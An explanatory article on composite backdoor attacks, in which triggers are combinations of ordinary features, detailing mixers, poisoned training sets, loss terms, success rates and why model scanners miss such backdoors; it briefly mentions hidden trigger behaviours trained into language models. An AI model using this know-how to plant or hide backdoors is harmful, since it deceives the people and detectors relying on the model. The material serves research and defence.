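# Composite Backdoor Attacks: Triggers Made from Ordinary Features, and Why Detectors Miss Them

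## Backdoors in neural networks and the two kinds of detector

A backdoor, or trojan, is a hidden behaviour that someone trains into a neural network and that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. On other inputs the network works normally. The classic trigger is a foreign mark, such as a coloured square in the corner of a photograph. The trigger of a composite backdoor is a combination of ordinary features that the network already recognises, each harmless alone. For example, a face recognition system with such a backdoor identifies person A and person B correctly when they appear separately, but reports person C when both appear in one picture. Lin, Xu and colleagues (2020) presented this design in *Composite Backdoor Attack for Deep Neural Network by Mixing Existing Benign Features* at the security conference CCS, and reported that two leading backdoor scanners of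 the time found none of the backdoors they had planted.

Researchers built most of the early detectors to find triggers that are foreign marks. Whether those detectors work depends on the traces that the older attacks leave in a network.

### How a few training samples plant a backdoor

An image classifier is a function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. It computes a score for each of a fixed set of classes and assigns the image to the class with the highest score. The trainer supplies images with labels that are meant to be correct, but the training procedure doesn't check them. An algorithm adjusts the weights step by step to reduce the total loss, which measures how far the network's answers are from the labels.

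Data poisoning exploits that gap. The attacker takes some training images, adds the same mark to each, changes their labels to the class the attacker wants (the target label, t) and puts them into the training set. Guo, Tondi and Barni (2021), in *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences*, write the resulting loss as a sum over the clean samples plus a sum over the poisoned ones. In simplified form:

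total loss = Σ L(f(x), y) over clean samples + Σ L(f(x'), t) over poisoned samples

Here f is the network, L the loss on one sample, x a clean image with its true label y, and x' a poisoned image. The clean part falls as the network learns its real task. The poisoned part falls as the network learns to output t for the poisoned images. These may have only the mark in common, so the mark is the easiest thing to learn from them. Clean images do not contain the mark, so learning it barely raises the clean part. Training therefore tends to produce a network that performs its real task on clean images and outputs t when the mark is present.

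Gao, Doan and colleagues (2020), in *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning*, distinguish backdoor attacks from two better-known attacks on machine learning. Conventional poisoning makes a model worse overall, which ordinary testing reveals. An adversarial example is an input that an attacker alters, usually by a calculation specific to that input, to fool a model that nobody has tampered with. A backdoor attacker chooses the trigger freely in advance and can reuse it.

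*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) is the standard historical example of a backdoor attack. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026), the final report of a US intelligence community research programme, calls it the first work on backdoors in image classifiers. Gu and colleagues started with a small network that read handwritten digits with 99.5% accuracy. Their simplest trigger was a single bright pixel in the bottom right corner, which is always dark in the original images. For each of the 90 ordered pairs of different digits, they trained a network to read the first digit as the second whenever the pixel was lit. In the least successful of the 90 attacks, the network still read all but 0.09% of the triggered images as the digit the attacker wanted. The error on clean images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, and in some cases it fell slightly.

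They then backdoored a network that classifies US traffic signs, photographed from a car, as stop, speed-limit or warning signs. The trigger was a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note. The network misclassified 90.3% of stop signs with the square as speed-limit signs. Its average accuracy on clean images was 89.3%, against 90.0% for a network without the backdoor. The team also put a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office, and the network classified a photograph of it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. This test used one photograph of one sign, so it shows that the attack can work on a physical sign but not how often it does.

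Later papers usually write the stamping of such a patch trigger as

x' = x(1 − m) + pm

where x is the clean image, p an image that holds the patch, and m a mask of the same size. The formula applies pixel by pixel. Where m is 1 the patch replaces the original pixel, and where m is 0 the original stays. For the single-pixel trigger, m is 1 in one place and 0 in the other 783 pixels of a 28 × 28 digit. Li, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Learning Backdoors*, give this as the typical form of a trigger, and Popovic, Sadeghi and colleagues (2025), in *DeBackdoor*, credit it to Neural Cleanse, which is a detector. The usual notation for BadNets-style attacks thus seems to owe something to the defending side. It also fixes one p and one m for every input. A composite trigger does not fit that description, since any photograph of person A together with any photograph of person B is meant to set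 it off.

### Clean accuracy and attack success rate

An attacker judges a backdoor by two numbers. Clean accuracy is the share of normal test inputs that the model classifies correctly, and it should stay close to that of a model without the backdoor. Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of inputs containing the trigger that the model assigns to the target label.

Suppose a classifier has ten classes and a test set of 1,000 images, 100 per class. A model without a backdoor classifies 950 correctly, for a clean accuracy of 95%. The backdoored version classifies 946 correctly, or 94.6%, a difference that a buyer would attribute to chance. The attacker then adds the trigger to the 900 images outside the target class, and the backdoored model assigns 864 of them to the target label. The attack success rate (ASR) is 864 / 900 = 96%.

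Papers differ on whether to count images that already belong to the target class when calculating the ASR. Guo and colleagues leave them out. Popovic and colleagues include them and argue that the difference is small, especially when the ASR is near 100%. But including them can mislead when the ASR is low. If a trigger moves only 9 of the 900 images from other classes into the target class, the ASR is 1%. Including the 100 target-class images, 95 of which the model recognises anyway, raises it to 104 / 1,000, or 10.4%.

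Evaluating a composite trigger also requires measuring the false trigger rate, the share of inputs without the complete trigger that still activate the backdoor. If A and B are two of the ten classes and the model sends 10 of their 200 single-subject images to C, the false trigger rate on those images is 5%, but clean accuracy over the whole test set drops by only one point. With more classes, the same false trigger rate on A and B would lower clean accuracy even less.

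### Who could plant a backdoor

Gao and colleagues count six points at which an attacker can get in. Three of them matter most here: a hired trainer, a publisher or seller of pretrained models, and a supplier of training data. (The others are poisoned software libraries, dishonest participants in collaborative training, and intruders who alter a model after it has gone into use.)

Training a large network takes more computing power than many organisations own, so they pay someone else to do it. In the scenario Gu and colleagues describe, the customer specifies the architecture, sends the training data, holds back a validation set and accepts the finished model only if it reaches an agreed accuracy on that set. The trainer controls the rest of the process, including the samples, labels, loss function and settings such as the learning rate. The accuracy check does little to catch a backdoor,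 because a validation set of ordinary images contains no triggers.

A publisher of pretrained models has the same freedom during training but loses control afterwards. Many users download a network and retrain part of it for their own task, which is called transfer learning. Gu and colleagues tested whether this removes a backdoor by retraining the last layers of their backdoored US sign network on clean images of Swedish signs. The new network scored 74.9% on clean images and 61.6% on images with the trigger. In a network derived from a US network without the backdoor, the same trigger lowered accuracy only from 72.7% to 70.2%. The backdoor therefore survived, though in a much weaker form. The attacker could strengthen it in advance by multiplying the input weights of the neurons that respond to the trigger. A factor of 20 lowered accuracy on triggered images to 45.1%, but also lowered accuracy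 on clean images to 68.3%.

The data supplier has the least control. Somebody else chooses the architecture, the loss, the rest of the data and sometimes even the labels. Guo and colleagues distinguish attacks that falsify labels from "clean-label" attacks, in which the legitimate trainer does the labelling. A small amount of poisoned data can still implant a backdoor. Li and colleagues describe a 2017-era attack on face recognition with a training set of 600,000 images. Five poisoned samples were enough when the trigger was a single specific image, and fifty when it was a pattern such as a pair of glasses. Reese and colleagues mention poisoning rates as low as 0.005% in some settings.

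The composite attack assumes the strongest of these positions. Lin and colleagues consider an attacker who knows the target network fully, can train or retrain it, and has access to the training set. They create poisoned samples with a mixer, a procedure that combines two training samples into one, and their training algorithm adds an extra term to the loss, which someone who only supplies data could not do. Their results therefore apply directly to dishonest trainers and publishers of pretrained models. Their threat model does not cover someone who can only slip samples into another party's dataset, so extending the results to that case would need separate justification.

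### Scanners and input checks

Some defences search the training data for poisoned samples, but a customer who receives a finished model from a dishonest trainer can't use them, because the customer never sees the data the trainer actually used. Reese and colleagues explain that the US programme TrojAI concentrated on inspecting models after training because organisations often get their models from vendors or public repositories, with little or no information about how they were made.

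Such a customer can still examine the model before using it, with a model scanner such as the well-known Neural Cleanse or ABS, the two that Lin and colleagues tried. The customer can also check each input as it arrives, with an input-level detector such as STRIP or Beatrix, the latter from *The "Beatrix" Resurrections* (2022). Gao and colleagues make a similar distinction between offline and online inspection, and they treat removing a backdoor as a separate task.

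A scanner checks the model itself, typically with a modest set of clean samples and no example of the trigger, so it has to search an enormous space of possible triggers. An input-level detector checks one input at a time. During an attack, it has the real trigger to examine, but it cannot find anything until the attacker uses the trigger, and it must keep false alarms rare across all legitimate inputs. Popovic and colleagues argue that developers of safety-critical systems, such as self-driving cars, have to determine whether a model is backdoored before deployment because they cannot wait for a user to come to harm. This is a good argument for scanning but a weaker one against also checking inputs, since the user has no other protection if the scanner misses a backdoor.

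The phrase "input-based detection" can refer to either kind of detector. It can mean trigger inversion, in which a scanner searches the space of inputs for a change that pushes most images to one label, or a check on each incoming input. The difference matters for composite backdoors because a failure of trigger inversion is no evidence that a check on incoming inputs would fail too. Below, "model scanner" means anything that examines the model before use, even if it generates inputs to do so, and "input-level detector" means only a check on live inputs.

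### The single-pattern assumption

Many early defences of both kinds rely on the assumption that a trigger is a single compact pattern that works on any input and dominates the prediction.

This picture was reasonable. A patch the size of a Post-it note is compact. An attacker wants it to work on any image, and poisoning many different images with the same mark encourages the network to respond to the mark whatever else is in the image. As evidence of dominance, Gu and colleagues found groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer of their traffic-sign network that were active only when the trigger was present. Lin and colleagues explain that, in general, poisoned training makes the patch so strong a feature of the target label that it outweighs everything else in the image. Scanners exploit this exceptionally strong link to expose the backdoor.

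Attackers had found ways to evade some detectors before composite triggers were introduced. Li and colleagues discuss "partial" backdoors, which respond to the trigger only on images from one chosen class. The network's response then depends on both the class and the mark, and detectors that expect a trigger to work on every class can miss the backdoor.

A composite trigger differs from this picture in other ways. It need not be compact, since it can consist of two whole faces or two topics in a news text. It has no fixed pattern, because different photographs of the same two people will work. Lin and colleagues also argue that it adds no new dominant feature to the network and only gives existing features a new consequence. In one of the two attack modes they describe, however, the presence of A and B also makes the network misclassify an image of a third person as C, so a defence that relies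 only on a trigger working across many inputs might still detect it.

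## How a composite trigger is built and trained into a model

Lin and colleagues start from something that happens in ordinary classifiers, with or without a backdoor. Researchers call a network's raw class scores logits, and a function called softmax turns them into shares that add up to 1:

share of class k = exp(z_k) / Σ exp(z_j)

Here z_k is the score of class k, and the sum runs over all classes. Suppose a face recognition network receives a picture of persons A and B and gives A a score of 9.0, B 8.5 and C 1.0. If these were the only classes, A's share would be 62%, B's 38% and C's close to zero. The network outputs "A", and a user who sees only that output cannot tell that B scored almost as high. According to Lin and colleagues, an input that contains features of several classes normally gets a large score for each of them, even though the network was trained to give one answer at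 a time.

They do not measure this separately, but research on ImageNet, a large photo collection with one official label per picture, suggests the same thing. Many of its pictures show several objects. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) reports that classifiers do worse on those pictures when only the official label counts as correct, and that the gap almost vanishes when the name of any object in the picture counts. *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet* (2024) attributes up to 60% of models' apparent errors to missing labels for other objects. Both results concern the top answer, so they support the claim about the runner-up only indirectly. In *CutMix*, Yun, Han and colleagues (2019) pasted part of one dog photograph into another and mapped which regions an ordinary network used as evidence for each breed. The network located both the Saint Bernard and the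 miniature poodle, which supports the claim more directly, but this was a single illustration.

The network therefore already has usable signals for A and B, and the attacker has to add a rule that connects them to C. In a much simplified version, let a and b measure the evidence for each person on a scale from 0 to 1. A unit that activates only when a + b exceeds 1.5 stays off when either person appears alone and turns on when both appear. Training then has to link that unit to C strongly enough that C's score exceeds those of A and B. Lin and colleagues call this condition "XOR-like", after the logical operation "exclusive or", because the network should answer A or B when exactly one of them is present and C when both are.

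### Three mixers for three kinds of data

To teach the network this rule, the attacker needs many samples that contain both A and B. Face datasets usually show one labelled person per picture, so Lin and colleagues make the samples with a mixer. The mixer has to preserve the features the network uses to recognise each class. Because these features are in different places in different kinds of data, the team designed three mixers.

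The half-concatenation mixer suits small images in which one object fills the frame. Images in CIFAR-10, a standard dataset with ten kinds of object, are only 32 × 32 pixels, and most of what they show affects the classification. The mixer splits two images in half and joins a half of one to a half of the other, for example half an airplane to half an automobile. Any single cut can remove an important feature, such as the airplane's tail, so the mixer varies the split at random to make each important feature likely to survive in some of the samples. The mixer is also used for the traffic sign images, which are equally small.

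Face pictures in the YouTube Face dataset are larger, at 224 × 224 pixels, and each has a bounding box, a rectangle that marks the position of the face. The crop-and-paste mixer cuts out one person's face along the box and pastes it into an unimportant part of the other person's picture, because joining halves would keep a lot of useless background. The attacker limits how far the two faces may overlap, and the mixer varies size, position and left-right orientation. One pair of photographs can yield many different samples, which keeps the network from associating the trigger with one arrangement.

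For text, Lin and colleagues used AG's News, a collection of news items on four topics. Their classifier is a recurrent network, which reads a text piece by piece and accepts any length, so the mixer doesn't have to fit two items into a fixed length. The mixer splits each item at its punctuation marks, which keeps the clauses intact, then replaces clauses of one item with clauses of the other or inserts them. In the basic setting, it joins the first half of one item to the second half of the other. In one example, a report of a 33-0 football score is followed by a clause about people who helped run a presidential election. The backdoored classifier assigns the complete football report to sports, the complete election story to world news, and the combination to business, although no keyword acts as the trigger. Finer settings alternate up to four pieces from the two items, in the pattern x1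 + y2 + x3 + y4.

Mixing training samples can be a legitimate way to make classifiers more accurate. CutMix, a technique that Yun and colleagues introduced, pastes part of one training image into another and divides the label in proportion to area, so a picture that is 60% dog and 40% cat is labeled 0.6 dog and 0.4 cat. The composite attack instead gives the whole label to C, who is not in the picture. An inspector who looked only at the images would have little reason to object to them.

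### Natural photographs for object detectors

An object detector draws a bounding box around each object in a photograph and names it, so its training photographs already show objects together. In COCO, a widely used detection dataset, the average picture contains 7.7 objects. Lin and colleagues could search such data for photographs containing suitable pairs and use them as poisoned samples, without a mixer.

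Their search compares the boxes in each photograph, using the area where two boxes overlap divided by the total area they cover (intersection over union, or IoU). The attacker can add spatial rules. One of their COCO triggers is a person holding an umbrella overhead, which the backdoored detector reports as a traffic light. A photograph qualifies under four conditions:

- The centre of the umbrella lies above the top edge of the person's box.
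- The centre of the person lies between the left and right edges of the umbrella's box.
- The IoU of the two boxes exceeds 0.07.
- The person's box has between 0.6 and 2.4 times the area of the umbrella's, which suggests that both are about equally far from the camera.

Other triggers have looser requirements. The detector reports a bowl when the bounding boxes of a cake and a knife overlap even slightly.

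Wenger, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Backdoor Datasets*, give separate evidence that public photo collections contain enough material for this. They searched ImageNet and Open Images for objects that often appear beside many other objects, such as jeans or a chair, and relabelled the photographs that showed them together. Networks trained on ten-class sets from Open Images assigned 68% of the pictures with the trigger object to the target class, while their clean accuracy fell from 79% to 72%. Each trigger was a single object, so the result supports relabelling as a method but does not test triggers that combine objects.

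Wenger and colleagues also excluded triggers related to people, such as "man" or "human hand", because these could appear in a picture by accident and activate the backdoor. The same concern applies to natural combinations. Lin and colleagues used an average of 836 COCO photographs per trigger, about 0.7% of the training data. A scene that common in a photo collection will also appear when the model is in use. Stricter spatial rules reduce accidental activations but leave the attacker with fewer samples.

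### The training set and the seam

For the tasks that need a mixer, Lin and colleagues write the modified training set as

D' = Dn + Dm + Dp

Let D be the original training set and D(K) the part of it with label K. The three parts are:

- **Dn**, the normal samples: a random selection from D with the original labels.
- **Dm**, the mixed samples: the mixer combines two samples from the same D(K), for a randomly chosen class K, and the result keeps the label K.
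- **Dp**, the poisoned samples: the mixer combines a sample from D(A) with one from D(B), and the result gets the label C.

In the face example, a mixed sample shows the same person twice in one picture, under that person's own name.

Mixed samples solve a problem that the mixer creates. When it joins two images, it leaves a seam where the pixel values change abruptly. If the training set contained only normal and poisoned samples, every picture with a seam would be labeled C. A seam is much easier to detect than a combination of two people, so the network would learn to output C whenever it detects a seam and might never learn the combination. The backdoor would then fail on a real photograph of A and B, which has no seam. It would also give the network the kind of strong new feature that scanners look for, as an experiment without mixed samples confirmed.

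Mixed samples put the seam into every class. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, each epoch, or round of training, contains 25,000 mixed samples, about 2,500 per class, and 5,000 poisoned samples. About 7,500 of these 30,000 pictures, or 25%, have the label C, so a network that labeled every picture with a seam as C would be wrong three times out of four. The seam still provides some information, since C is about three times as common among these pictures as any other class. But the network can only get the remaining labels right by using the contents of the two halves.

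The manufactured pictures also never show A beside a third person with an ordinary label. Mixed samples always combine two samples of one class, so the only manufactured pictures with two different people are those of A and B. A looser rule, such as "two different faces mean C", would fit these data just as well. Clean accuracy and attack success rate would not reveal that the model had learned such a rule, because the normal test pictures show one person and the triggered ones show both A and B. Only the false trigger rate on other pairs could reveal it. Detection data have less of this problem, since they naturally include photographs of people near an umbrella that nobody is holding overhead.

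*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) trains conditional behaviours into language models using data in which about half of the backdoor-related examples contain the trigger. The other half are deliberate near misses, prompts close in meaning to the trigger but followed by ordinary answers.

### The training loop

At the start of each epoch, the procedure of Lin and colleagues discards the previous training set and builds a new D'. It draws fresh normal samples, has the mixer produce fresh mixed and poisoned ones, and trains the network on all three parts together. The loss has two terms:

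loss = cross-entropy over D' + α × contrastive loss over the samples with label A, B or C

Cross-entropy, the standard loss for classifiers, is the negative logarithm of the share that the network gives to a sample's label. In the earlier example, the network gave C a share of about 0.02% for the picture of A and B. If that picture is labeled C, its cross-entropy is about 8.5, and this falls to about 0.1 once C's share reaches 90%. This term alone pushes the network to classify normal and mixed samples correctly and to output C for the poisoned ones.

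The contrastive term works on embeddings, the lists of numbers by which the network represents inputs internally. In its usual form, for two samples whose embeddings are a distance d apart, it adds

- d² if the two have the same label, and
- max(0, m − d)² if they have different labels,

where m is a chosen margin. Samples with the same label thus move closer together, and samples with different labels move apart until they are at least m away from each other. A composite of A and B has the label C, so this term pulls it towards ordinary photographs of C and away from photographs of A alone or B alone. The weight α sets how much this counts against the cross-entropy. Lin and colleagues say that the term makes training more stable. They give neither a value for α nor a result without the term, so its contribution is unknown.

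Rebuilding the data each epoch helps because a network that saw the same few hundred poisoned samples every time might learn only those pictures. Mixing takes little computation compared with training. If A and B each have about 468 photographs, the average in the face dataset, there are about 219,000 ways to pair them, even before the mixer varies size and position. Over 20 epochs, a network that receives 467 poisoned samples per epoch could see more than 9,000 different ones.

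The attacker can train a network from scratch or retrain part of an existing one. For the face network, Lin and colleagues retrained only the last three layers, which are fully connected, and left the 13 convolutional layers unchanged. The attack added 1.6 hours to the training time, bringing it to 13.2 hours. It increased training time by 72% on CIFAR-10, where the network is small and mixing takes a larger share of the work.

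Face verification needs a different loss because a verification system has no fixed list of people. It accepts two pictures as the same person if their embeddings are close enough. Lin and colleagues trained on triplets, each made up of an anchor picture, a picture that should be close to it and one that should be far away. Some triplets keep ordinary pictures of A and B away from C and from the composites. Others use a composite as the anchor, with C as the close picture and A or B as the distant one, or use C as the anchor and a composite as the close picture. This training moves the embedding of a composite of A and B close to C's, even though the model doesn't output class labels.

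Two later projects ran the published code, so neither is a separate implementation. *The "Beatrix" Resurrections* repeated the CIFAR-10 attack, in which the model classifies an image containing both an airplane and an automobile as a bird. *EX-RAY* (2021), which shares two authors with the composite attack paper, reports training five CIFAR-10 networks of another architecture with composite backdoors, so the procedure does not depend on one network design.

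### Why the poisoned share falls as classes increase

The number of poisoned samples differs widely between tasks. In the four that use a mixer, Lin and colleagues replaced half of the normal samples with mixed ones and then added the poisoned samples:

| Task | Classes | Normal | Mixed | Poisoned | Poisoned share | Original samples per class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topics | 4 | 60,000 | 60,000 | 12,000 | 9.1% | 30,000 |
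| Objects (CIFAR-10) | 10 | 25,000 | 25,000 | 5,000 | 9.1% | 5,000 |
| Traffic signs | 43 | 17,644 | 17,644 | 820 | 2.3% | 820 |
| Faces | 1,283 | 299,983 | 299,983 | 467 | 0.08% | 467 |

The last column is the size of the original training set divided by the number of classes, rounded down. For the three image tasks, it equals the number of poisoned samples because Lin and colleagues set the poisoned share in inverse proportion to the number of classes.

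This rule balances the reliability of the backdoor against accuracy on normal inputs. Adding poisoned samples improves the first but hurts the second, because each one is labeled C but contains features of A and B. The effect depends on how many there are relative to the other samples of A, B and C. An average person in the face dataset has about 467 pictures in each epoch, half normal and half mixed. Adding 467 composites gives C about twice as many samples as anyone else, which the network can handle. At the 9% share used for news topics, C would get about 60,000 composites, more than 100 times as many samples as an average person, and training would strongly push the network to answer C too often.

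With four news topics, each class is large, so the attacker needs far more poisoned samples to influence the network. Under the rule for images, Lin and colleagues would have used 30,000, or 20% of the training set. They used 12,000 and do not explain the difference, so the rule is a rough guide and not a requirement of the attack.

The 0.08% figure also needs care when compared with other attacks, because it describes one epoch of a procedure that creates new poisoned samples every epoch. An attacker who slips a fixed set of files into another party's data has only the same few samples throughout training.

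### Trigger only, and trigger plus another object

After training, the attacker no longer needs the mixer, because two people can stand in front of the same camera instead. Lin and colleagues distinguish two ways of using the backdoor.

In **trigger-only** mode, the input contains A and B and nothing else of interest, and the network outputs C. A single-label classifier has no fully correct answer for such a picture, but an ordinary one would output the label of one of the two people present. This mode makes little sense for a patch trigger, because a yellow square alone is not a traffic sign and nobody expects a sign classifier to label it usefully. Two faces in one picture, however, are a natural input for a face recognition system.

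In **trigger-plus-other** mode, the input also contains a member of another class, K. Attackers usually use patch triggers this way. For example, the attacker adds the faces of A and B to the background of a photograph of a fourth person, and the network identifies that person as C. In the news task, the model classifies a story about a Microsoft product release as business news when it includes clauses about a soldier's court sentence and a young footballer.

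The poisoned samples contain only A and B, so training includes no example of the second mode. Lin and colleagues left such examples out because features of other classes would interfere with learning the combination. The backdoor still works on these inputs, though with a somewhat lower success rate. They attribute the drop to competition from the features of K.

They did not test the second mode on every task. CIFAR-10 and traffic sign images have too little room for three objects. Object detectors label each object separately, so an umbrella elsewhere in a photograph does not change a car's label.

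### The attempt without training data

Lin and colleagues first assumed an attacker who has the trained network but not its training data, and tried to generate substitute samples from the network itself. The method, called model inversion, starts with an arbitrary image and adjusts its pixels step by step to raise the network's score for a chosen class. The resulting image often looks nothing like the real object, but the network assigns it to that class with high confidence.

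They tried this on CIFAR-10 in two ways. In one, they generated an "airplane" and an "automobile" separately and combined them with the mixer. In the other, they searched for a single image that raised the scores for both classes. Networks trained on either kind of sample responded poorly to the trigger and became less accurate on normal images. The paper reports no figures for these attempts.

Lin and colleagues attribute the failure to a lack of variety in the samples. The search tends to arrive at the same few combinations of features, whereas a composite trigger has to work for any photograph of A with any photograph of B. The original network never had to learn the many ways the two can appear together, so an attacker can't extract that information from it. An earlier attack succeeded with inverted samples, but its trigger was a simple patch, which requires much less learning. The failed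 attempts rule out samples made by these two methods, but they don't show that an attacker needs the exact original data, since real photographs of the same classes from another source remain untested.

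## How well the attack works, and under what conditions

The attack succeeds on most triggered inputs when it uses real training data. Lin and colleagues planted backdoors in networks for seven tasks. In the four classification tasks, the backdoored networks gave the target label to 81–89% of the inputs that contained only the trigger. Their accuracy on clean inputs was at most 1.2 percentage points lower than that of networks without backdoors.

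| Task | Dataset | Triggered test inputs | Clean accuracy, no backdoor | Clean accuracy, backdoor | ASR, trigger only | ASR, trigger plus other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 82.7% | 82.4% | 80.8% | – |
| Traffic signs | GTSRB | 900 | 94.5% | 94.0% | 85.6% | – |
| Faces | YouTube Face | 500 | 99.7% | 99.7% | 86.3% | 81.7% |
| News topics | AG's News | 1,900 | 89.7% | 88.5% | 89.2% | 84.1% |
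| Object detection | COCO | 290 | 0.568 mAP | 0.567 mAP | 0.721 mAP | – |
| Object detection | VOC | 290 | 0.737 mAP | 0.734 mAP | 0.678 mAP | – |
| Object detection | ILSVRC | 290 | 0.646 mAP | 0.632 mAP | 0.536 mAP | – |

GTSRB is a German collection of traffic sign photographs, and VOC and ILSVRC come from object-detection competitions. A dash marks a test the team did not run. Lin and colleagues say the success rate of the clean networks on triggered inputs is very low, but give no figures.

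With 1,000 test pictures, chance could shift the CIFAR-10 result by about 2.4 points either way. The choice of classes may matter more. Ten classes allow 360 combinations of two trigger labels and a target, and the reported success rates cover only one, with airplane and automobile as the trigger and bird as the target. Object-detection scores on COCO differed between triggers. They were 0.769 for a person holding an umbrella overhead (reported as a traffic light), 0.75 for a person walking a dog (a stop sign) and 0.645 for a cake and a knife (a bowl).

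### What the detection scores measure

An object detector produces a list of boxes, each with a label and a confidence score. Mean average precision (mAP) measures the quality of the whole list. A box counts as correct if it has the right label and its IoU with the true box is at least 0.5. For each class, the evaluator goes through the boxes from most to least confident and, at each correct box, records the precision, the share of boxes so far that are correct. In its simplest form, average precision is the sum of these values divided by the number of true objects in the class, and mAP is the mean of the average precisions across classes.

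Suppose four triggered photographs should each produce one false traffic light. The detector's traffic-light boxes, ranked by confidence, are correct, wrong, correct and correct, and it misses the false light in the remaining photograph. The precision at the correct boxes is 1, 2/3 and 3/4, so the average precision is (1 + 2/3 + 3/4) / 4 = 0.60, although the attack worked in three of the four photographs, or 75%. Average precision can also overstate an attack's success, because it counts low-confidence boxes that a system in use would discard.

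The COCO score of 0.721 therefore does not mean that the attack worked in 72.1% of the photographs. But Lin and colleagues count it as a success rate when they average all seven trigger-only results in the table to get their headline attack success rate of 76.5%. The four classification tasks average 85.5%, and the three detection tasks average 0.645 mAP. The paper's average accuracy loss of 0.5% also mixes the two measures. *BadDet+* (2026), which studies object-detector backdoors triggered by coloured squares, reports mAP and attack success rate separately.

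The detector's performance on ordinary objects is a better baseline for the detection scores. On COCO, the backdoored detectors scored higher on the planted objects (0.721) than on the normal test set (0.567), although the two scores cover different objects and photographs. On ILSVRC they scored lower on the planted objects (0.536 against 0.632), which Lin and colleagues attribute to that dataset's poorer annotations. ILSVRC also had the largest loss of normal performance among the detection backdoors. A backdoor triggered by a keyboard and a mouse, which the detector reports as a toaster, lowered normal mAP from 0.646 to 0.624.

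### Triggers made without the mixer

In the four classification tasks, the same mixers produced the main test inputs and the poisoned training samples. To check that the backdoor doesn't depend on the mixers, Lin and colleagues edited face images by hand in Photoshop. The attack succeeded on 8 of 9 images that contained only the trigger, and on 7 of 9 that also contained another person.

Nine images give only a rough estimate. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 52% to almost 100% for the first result and from about 40% to 97% for the second. Even these ranges assume that the images are a random sample of possible attacks, but the researchers made the images. The images were also edited, so the paper doesn't test the face backdoor on an ordinary photograph of A and B together.

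The backdoor can work without the mixer. In object detection, a few photographs the team took of a person holding an umbrella activated it. For news topics, the team wrote short texts that change subject naturally. One reports that the Israeli army has sealed off the Gaza Strip, then continues, after "By the way", with a baseball win for Cleveland. Another starts with the baseball and introduces the Gaza report as the latest world news. The classifier labels both as business. These examples are too few to estimate how often the backdoor works without the mixer.

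The detection experiments provide stronger evidence because all their main test inputs were natural photographs. Lin and colleagues also trained one COCO detector on umbrella scenes made with a mixer and another on natural umbrella scenes. On natural test photographs, the mixer-trained detector scored 0.727 and the other scored 0.769. At least for this trigger, training on artificial combinations therefore carried over to real ones with a modest loss.

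*Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World* (2020) reports a similar result for single objects. Face recognition networks trained on pictures with digitally added sunglasses or bandanas responded to real ones about as often as to digital ones. The success rate of the sunglasses trigger fell from 99% to 81% when the researchers moved it off the face. By contrast, Lin and colleagues varied the size and position of the second face in 1,000 pictures and found the success rate largely stable. This may be an advantage of using a face as part of the trigger, because a face recognition network already responds to faces wherever they appear.

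### More people, more targets and partial retraining

A trigger can include more than two people. In the face task, the ASR was 86.3% with two people in the trigger, 85.0% with three and 83.6% with four. Lin and colleagues also planted up to three backdoors in one network, each with its own trigger and target. The ASR was 86.3% with one target, 85.6% with two and 84.4% with three. Clean accuracy never fell below 99.6%. Each test used 500 images, so the margin of error is about 3 points either way, and the small declines could be due to chance.

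The result for four people does not prove that the network requires all four, because the ASR could be just as high if any three were enough to activate the backdoor. Testing this would require pictures with one of the four missing, and the paper reports no such test.

Success depends much more on how much of the network the attacker can retrain. The CIFAR-10 network has seven trainable layers. Starting from a clean network, Lin and colleagues retrained only the last few:

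| Layers trained | Clean accuracy | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Last 1 | 80.9% | 22.5% |
| Last 3 | 82.7% | 62.8% |
| Last 5 | 82.3% | 77.0% |
| All 7, from scratch | 82.4% | 80.8% |

An attacker who can change only the final layer can use only the features the earlier layers already compute, and on CIFAR-10 these were not enough. In the face network, however, retraining the last three of 16 layers gave the full 86.3%. The difference may be because the face mixer keeps both faces whole, while the CIFAR-10 mixer cuts each object in half. The earlier layers of a clean CIFAR-10 network may respond poorly to half an airplane.

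The make-up of the training data also affects the ASR. Without mixed samples, the CIFAR-10 backdoor reached an ASR of 98.4%, but the network had learned to respond to the seam. A high ASR on mixer-made pictures can therefore come from the wrong backdoor. Without normal samples, the ASR was 79.9% and clean accuracy fell to 78.7%. In the news task, cutting the texts into up to four pieces instead of two lowered the ASR from 89.2% to 86.7%, but raised clean accuracy from 88.5% to 89.7%, the same as a clean network's.

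### Face verification

A face verification network can also verify people who were not in its training data. Lin and colleagues trained one on YouTube Face with the triplets described earlier, using embeddings of 1,024 numbers.

On Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), a dataset with a different set of people, the network classified 88.6% of normal inputs correctly, and the attack success rate (ASR) was 80.1%. The attack therefore also works on networks that have no class label for C and only compare embeddings.

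Lin and colleagues give no LFW result for a clean network, so we can't tell how much the backdoor reduced accuracy, or how often a clean network would also have accepted the composites as C. The backdoor is also tied to particular people. The training triplets contained pictures of A, B and C, so the experiment doesn't show that the attack would work with three people who weren't in the triplets.

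### Lower success than patch triggers

Lin and colleagues cite success rates of up to 99% for BadNets, well above the 81% to 89% that the composite attack reaches in their own main classification tests. A similar gap appears in *UNIT* (2024), a defence paper that tests 14 other backdoor attacks on CIFAR-10. Before any defence is applied, those attacks have an average ASR of 98.4%, with BadNets at 100%. The weakest reaches 82.8%, slightly above the composite attack's 80.8%.

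That comparison is not entirely fair, because the networks in *UNIT* are more accurate, classifying about 94% of clean pictures correctly. A network that misclassifies one in six ordinary pictures will also miss some airplanes and automobiles in composites. Lower accuracy cannot be the whole explanation, though, because the face network recognised 99.7% of normal pictures and still missed the trigger in about one case in seven. Recognising any view of A together with any view of B is probably harder to learn than recognising a fixed mark.

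The composite attack also requires more access, because the attacker has to control the training process. In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (2017), the attacker only adds samples to the training data. These samples are face pictures with a random pattern blended in, and with 115 of them the attack succeeds more than 97% of the time.

A success rate of 80% to 90% is enough for some attackers. Someone who can try again with another photograph or a slightly different pose may need only one success. The 10% to 20% failure rate matters far more if a failed attempt raises an alarm.

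### Accidental activation

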